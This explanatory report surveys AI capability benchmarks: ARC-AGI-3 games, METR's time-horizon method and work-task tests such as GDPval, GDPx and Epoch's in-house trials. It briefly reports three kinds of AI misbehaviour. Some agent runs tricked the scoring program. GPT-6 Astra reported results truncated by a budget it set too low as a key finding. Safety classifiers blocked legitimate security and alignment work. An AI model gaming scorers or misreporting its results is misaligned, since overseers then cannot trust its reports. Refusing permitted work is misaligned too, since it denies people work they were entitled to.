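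Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, and Tetris, Frogger and Pong also appear in the logs. Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push objects, but it kept clicking targets and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to find the right one and then fail to act on it.

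Opus 5 did far better in July. It finished five public games that no model had beaten before, and ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model translated game situations into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

Many smaller models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55%, despite scoring 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A model can therefore do well on the grid puzzles in the first two benchmarks and still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

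### What the harness supplies

With the standard harness, a model sees the current grid, a record of past moves and any notes it wrote in its replies, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found in July that losing that reasoning forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost access to its early experiments too.

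The provider adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer built for its own products. On the public games, keeping Sol's private reasoning and summarizing long histories raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol generated one-sixth as much text.

That result casts some doubt on the May diagnosis. A model that loses all its reasoning after each move is likely to keep revisiting questions it has already settled, much as GPT-5.5 did. That loss less obviously explains why Opus 4.7 persisted in its mistakes.

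ARC Prize had reasons for keeping the harness bare. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers could see, so the harness seems to have carried over to some new games and not others.

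After OpenAI published its July results, Chollet said he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes one kind of score for comparing models on equal terms and another for measuring how well a model plays with its developer's memory features.

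Scores achieved with and without an adapter are not directly comparable. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 62.7% without it, which is still a very large rise over Sol in two months.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next.

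With the adapter, Astra hardly needed to think at all. These are four of the six settings for reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
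| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Turning the reasoning down didn't save money, presumably because a model that plays worse takes more turns. Oddly, turning reasoning off beat setting it to low in the standard harness. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

More elaborate harnesses got older models through all the public games. NVIDIA put Opus 5 inside an agent with long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, and it cleared all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves. With the harness in *Schema* (2026), Claude Fable 5 finished the same levels using 57% of the human action total. Both results suggest models released before Astra could already handle such games if other software helped manage their memory. They are weaker evidence about performance on new games, since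 the public ones had been available for months. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect scores and treats them as saturation of the public set only.

### Astra against the median player

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize describes this as matching and surpassing human parity. If anything, that understates the result, because the baseline is the median of the people who completed each level, so a typical successful player would beat it only about half the time.

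Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it invented. In one game, "9−=(39,4)" gave the coordinates of a control, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for adjusting two mechanisms in order. Earlier models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it built a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Human players had no such tools, so the PRO-LONG results reflect the combined performance of the model and its software.

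In August 2025, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported "a clear divide" between people and AI in efficiency. The winner of its preview competition had needed about 256,000 moves to complete 18 levels, mostly by well-informed trial and error. ARC Prize expected people to keep their lead, because it thought that even an AI able to solve the games would have to explore far more than a person does. Brute-force programs still have to, but the best language models generally play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

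AI systems cost more than human testers. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus if they finished it. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. These costs don't affect the score, because moves are the only resource it counts.

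### Practice on similar games

Astra's score would mean less if its developers had trained it on thousands of games like these. ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025 and 25 public ones in March 2026, so developers have had plenty of time to make similar games. *Schema* notes that models whose training data ends before the public release had reached at most 30% with the standard harness. Practice on similar games could explain why later models score higher, but those models are also better at most other things.

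The most direct evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but its gain on Witness was much smaller, and it roughly tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 there, according to The Decoder. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be chance, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Both agree that Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole. Nobody has published a comparable test of Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the public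 datasets used to train it in broad terms, such as source code and reference materials.

To guard against this, ARC Prize designed the private games to use different mechanics from the public ones and requires companies not to retain the semi-private games after a test. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that the semi-private games have leaked. The gap is hard to interpret, because the launch paper describes the public games as easier while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. A secret format would be a stronger defence. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses positions from a variant of a well-known game, but Epoch AI does not reveal which game, so developers cannot easily prepare for it.

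Practice on similar games probably explains part of the rise, though surely not all of it. Better memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score without any new training, and the private games still require a player to discover rules in combinations it has not seen. How much practice matters also depends on the definition of efficiency. Chollet's formula counts relevant training as experience, so a model that had practiced on a million similar games would get less credit for the same result. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves in the game itself. By that measure, the best models now learn these games more efficiently than people do. Counting all prior experience would be much harder, for people as well as models, since many of the human testers had presumably spent years playing video games.

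### What the games leave out

As Push to Talk's article explains, an unsolved ARC-AGI benchmark is good evidence that AGI has not arrived, because ordinary people can do the tasks. Solving the benchmark is much weaker evidence for AGI. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI had arrived, and repeated this when Astra saturated it.

Its reason is that the games are tightly bounded. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. A player can take as long as it likes over each move, and people finish most games in a few minutes. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who disagree and from feedback that may arrive weeks later or never, and still remember what they learned the following month. Astra's result is strong evidence of quick learning within a single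 session, but a game that lasts a few hundred moves can't test whether a system can learn from conflicting advice and delayed feedback, or remember the lessons a month later. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where there may be no winning position.

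## How long a task can AI complete?

People finish most ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes, but a programmer may spend days on a single feature. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon for longer work. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

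METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human time is a measure of a task's difficulty, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A week-long time horizon therefore does not mean that Astra works for a week. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

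### From timed work to a curve

METR produces a horizon in five steps:

1. It assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
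3. The AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. It simplifies to

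success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^slope)

METR estimates a 50% horizon and a slope for each model. A steep slope means the model succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails at nearly all longer ones. With a shallow slope, its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

### What GPT-5's curve implies

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the slope, which measures how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (25 ÷ 137)^slope must equal 1/4, which gives a slope of ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25), or about 0.81. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

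At a 99% success rate, the odds are 99 to 1, and the same formula gives a task length of 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.81) minutes, or about 30 seconds for a person. A model with an even chance of completing a two-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks that short.

That last figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical problems, also tries a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, so every extra minute of work carries the same risk of failure. The table applies both curves to GPT-5, keeping its 50% horizon fixed.

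| Success rate | Task length, METR's curve | Task length, constant-risk curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time reliably. Faulty tasks would also strongly affect the result, since even a perfect model could not score above 99% if one scoring program in a hundred were broken.

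METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at much the same rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations, the two horizons are not fully independent. Both come from the same two-parameter curve, whose top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

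A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon dropped because the curve fitted to the results no longer had to be shallow to account for odd failures on easy tasks.

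A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If every attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Much of the unreliability therefore comes from models consistently failing on particular tasks.

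### The trend and the ceiling

METR's original paper, in March 2025, reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

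Part of the change came from new estimates for the same models. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. These are some of the horizons on the 228 tasks; the Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

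| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
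| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. Its software had been penalizing steep curves by mistake, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks that were too hard for the model. A time horizon is easy to estimate when a model completes most tasks shorter than the horizon and fails most of the longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures among the longest tasks, the estimate of the 50% point depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

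A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR removed the tasks whose text and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate.

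The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it quickly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but reported that the tasks were not hard enough to provide one (METR, 2026).

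### Tasks that take a week

METR extended its tests in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones did. It also includes tests of judgement, on which models still do worse than people.

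In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold if it doubled every seven months.

The working week is a round figure for Astra's time horizon, but it is close to what the trend predicts. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, and doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 45 hours by Astra's release in September. The exact number is still very uncertain, because Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been 5 hours or 66.

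Progress has outpaced forecasts. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By March, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100, though she doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to check.

Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon makes sense for work that takes weeks, because she suspects that many month-long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the result of the last. In a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory system, and the project may even benefit from a written plan that separates the parts.

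If that were entirely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some copies would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would replace any one worker's memory. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of tickets doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that sense might take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do. She thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, although in March she was unsure how far it would go.

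A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, rather than one person. A project that a team could finish in a week would then count as a week-long task, however many hours of labour it took. This would make long horizons more meaningful, though timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

### How far to trust the numbers

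Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double, but the ratios between horizons, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

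With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress. An error of that size matters a good deal when deciding whether to give a model a particular job today, but much less when forecasting the year in which models will manage month-long projects.

METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, which biases the horizons downwards. If three of four professionals give up on a task and the fourth finishes in two hours, the task is harder than one that all four finish in two hours, but both count as two-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

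Random error in the task times probably has the opposite effect, inflating the leading models' horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Several of the tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be there because their times were overestimated. One correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The two biases might roughly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

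ErnestScribbler could not test for one error in the human times that could change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and progress would be faster than the chart suggests. The doubling time was stable in this reanalysis, but it also depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks of January 2026 shortened it by a fifth, a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times.

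Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined a more basic assumption in METR's curve, that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results, together with a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

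Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. The estimates for the newest models changed less because their horizons are well beyond the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the result, they got almost exactly METR's chart. METR's line therefore looks like a good record of ability at software tasks, even where the conversion to minutes is doubtful. But a time horizon is useful mainly because it is expressed in minutes. Without them, it is an abstract scale like Epoch's index, on which equal gains need not be equally impressive.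 Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may again stop rising steadily among tasks longer than 30 hours, the range in which METR now has to measure.

The straight-line trend is a less reliable guide to the future than it looks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the horizons. All four match the past data about equally well but then diverge sharply. METR's own comparison, which covers models up to March 2025, favoured exponential growth over linear growth or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown since, but a trend that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does.

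### Beyond software

A time horizon measures a system's level of ability on the tasks tested, not the breadth of its abilities. Two systems with the same 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks could differ widely in how well they interpret an X-ray or plan a conference, because the suite contains no such tasks.

In July 2025, METR extended the idea to nine other benchmarks, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons were growing at broadly similar rates in these fields but differed greatly in length. METR expects a single model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model might manage a week of programming but only a few minutes of other work. Describing how general such a system is would require a separate horizon for each field.

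Even research inside AI companies may be much harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style 80% horizons for the same models. The horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they were extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not measured by METR, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

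A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so in some fields it may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found little connection between human time and difficulty for AI on questions about videos. That is not surprising, since a person needs an hour to watch an hour of film even if the question about it is easy. Another group found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the connection is that weak, a curve will still cross 50% somewhere, but you can't tell much about whether AI can do a job from how long it takes a person.

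The people who set the times also differ from most people at work, because METR's contractors come to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. This makes the comparison fair to the AI, which has no background either. But a programmer who has maintained the same system for years may need only 20 minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of making that repair, so its horizon is only 20 minutes when measured in the experienced programmer's time.

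METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They have explicit instructions, can be scored automatically, and don't require dealing with other people. In METR's original paper, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did substantially worse when their results were graded on overall quality instead of by automatic tests.

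## Do test scores predict performance in real jobs?

Few employers can mark work with a program, as METR does. Most get a report, a drawing or a spreadsheet and have to decide whether it is good enough to use. Since autumn 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from this kind of work. Models that do very well on exam-like tests often do badly on these benchmarks, but the results depend heavily on which jobs the designers sampled and how they judge the output.

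### Four samples of work

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another professional in the same occupation compares the model's version with a human one, without knowing which is which.

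A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, released a test that uses whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who had already done the work. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product, such as an architectural design or a video game. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

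*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 250 experts, many of whom submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers turn each project into a task on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software installed. Code then checks the agent's output, often against a reference file that the agent can't see.

The newest of the four is *GDPx*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. Fourteen specialist data companies helped make the 206 tasks.

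| Test | Source of tasks | Scoring | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | professionals in 44 occupations | experts compare two unlabelled deliverables | a professional's version | best model won or tied just under half at launch in September 2025; over 80% by spring 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work | the freelancer's version | 2.5% for the best agent, October 2025 |
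| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks, many from experts' past projects | code | an expert's reference file or rubric | under 10% on the hardest tier for the best agent, June 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 tasks from specialist companies | pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others | not part of the score | 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

The 2025 scores are only starting points because the models tested are several generations old, but they are still useful for comparing the tests. In results that came within about a month of each other, models of the same generation nearly matched professionals on GDPval but completed almost nothing on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks's checklist of human abilities, completed 1.7% of the index's freelance projects.

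Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of work involved. They say GDPval measures tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web, whereas the freelance projects lean towards design, audio and video, and must be completed from start to finish. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in task length, type of output and standard for success, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters most.

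### Who decides whether the work is good enough

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office and professional work, divides evaluation into three decisions: which result to inspect, which properties to judge and how to judge them. Deciding how to judge the properties causes the most trouble.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, lists of requirements that an evaluator ticks off, but found that a design could meet the requirements and still look amateurish. So they asked evaluators to compare the AI's whole deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. In 45.6% of the failures the work was of poor quality, and in 35.7% it was incomplete.

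The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but that rate alone is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The judgements are probably much better than random, since many of the faults were obvious. Agreement will be a more meaningful check once agents succeed more often.

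Sun and colleagues use code instead of human judges, which makes marking cheap and repeatable, but some work has to change before code can mark it. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nothing in it can be checked objectively. They prefer to have the agent reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Reproducing a game takes real skill, but the agent doesn't have to decide what would make it fun.

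Even with such restrictions, the tasks were hard. The best agent at launch, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, though it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On the hardest tier, the main combinations of model and harness averaged under 1%.

Some models have safety classifiers, filters that block requests that look dangerous, and these sometimes stop legitimate tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) publish one ranking with those fields and another without them, and think either could be called correct. The ranking without them is the better guide to capability, because a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. But an employer who needs a security audit gains nothing from a model that refuses to do one,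 however able it is.

The second ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main ranking requires a complete pass. At launch, almost every model scored zero in both fields on the main ranking, which gave a nearly correct contract the same score as a useless one.

### Which jobs count as general

The four groups disagree about which jobs a benchmark should include. OpenAI chose occupations within its nine sectors by each occupation's total wages. Sun and colleagues started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, left out sectors whose core work isn't digital, and grouped the rest into 55 subfields. When they sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into the same subfields, 13 of the 55 had no coverage.

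Mazeika and colleagues considered O*NET too, but decided that it described long-term occupations better than freelance work. They used Upwork's 64 categories instead and ended up with projects in 23 of them. They had excluded physical work, projects that require contact with other people, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results.

Kan and colleagues think that sampling by share of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where an advanced model is worth its high price, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but less sense for testing generality, because a system could master all 11 fields and still be of no use to an insurance office.

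A benchmark's mix of tasks can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes 80% of routine office tasks but only 10% of difficult technical ones. It scores 73% on a benchmark with nine office tasks for every technical one, and 17% if the proportions are reversed. Changing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula can have the same effect, because it changes how much weight each environment gets.

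Designers also choose how hard the tasks are. Kan and colleagues, who made GDPx, discuss the expertise it takes to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model when GDPx launched, scored 12%. Because the tasks were picked for difficulty, that score doesn't mean AI can do only 12% of the work in those fields. The group also calls GDPval inadequate for current models because it predates the wide use of AI agents. Their own test competes with GDPval, but GDPval's high scores do suggest that it has little room left to measure improvement.

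All four tests cover only work done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, explicitly adopts this limit by defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A nurse may write care plans as well as GDPval's experts do, but she also has to persuade a frightened patient to take his medicine.

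### Epoch tests its own jobs

Epoch AI took a narrower approach and looked only at work within its own organization. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI. The AI failed all of them, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger attempt in October. Six models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart add that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one try at each task, with no human help. Epoch then marked the results with rubrics based on what it expects of its staff.

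Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that depended on judgement. Models with public weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The most instructive failure came when GPT-6 Astra had to design and run a pilot experiment on other AI models. A pilot is a small trial that researchers use to find problems before the full study. Astra set the models' token budget, the amount of text each was allowed to generate, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again.

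Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from when it made a chart, but it crammed in so much information that the message was hard to find. Epoch's designer, given the same task, drew a clean and simple chart. So a lack of background can't fully explain the failures.

Fable 5.1 did better on simpler charts. The study originally included a basic chart-making task, but Epoch removed it because the model produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

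The score becomes harder to interpret over time if Epoch drops each task that AI learns to do. The remaining tasks would always be ones AI can't do yet, so the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over more and more of the office's work. Counting the tasks handed over to AI would measure that progress better.

In November, Hong ran the test again on six models, including two new ones, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch's capability index, where it led Fable 5.1 by more than half a year of progress at the recent rate. The new models may well have done better work than the old ones, since a pass mark doesn't show improvement below it.

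Eleven tasks at one small research organization can't represent the whole economy. Epoch's staff also wrote the rubrics and did the marking, and other employers may be less exacting. On the other hand, most of Epoch's work is data, code and writing, which should suit language models better than most jobs.

In a separate Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar weakness in research. They asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human researchers' technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain. This early version of the study uses only one paper for comparison, so the low score might partly reflect an unusually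 good paper.

### How 65% can mean no finished tasks

A model could average 65% over 11 tasks by doing seven perfectly and almost nothing on the other four, in which case an employer could give it those seven. It could also reach that average by doing about two-thirds of what each task required and finishing none. Epoch's results were of the second kind. According to Hong and colleagues, every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it.

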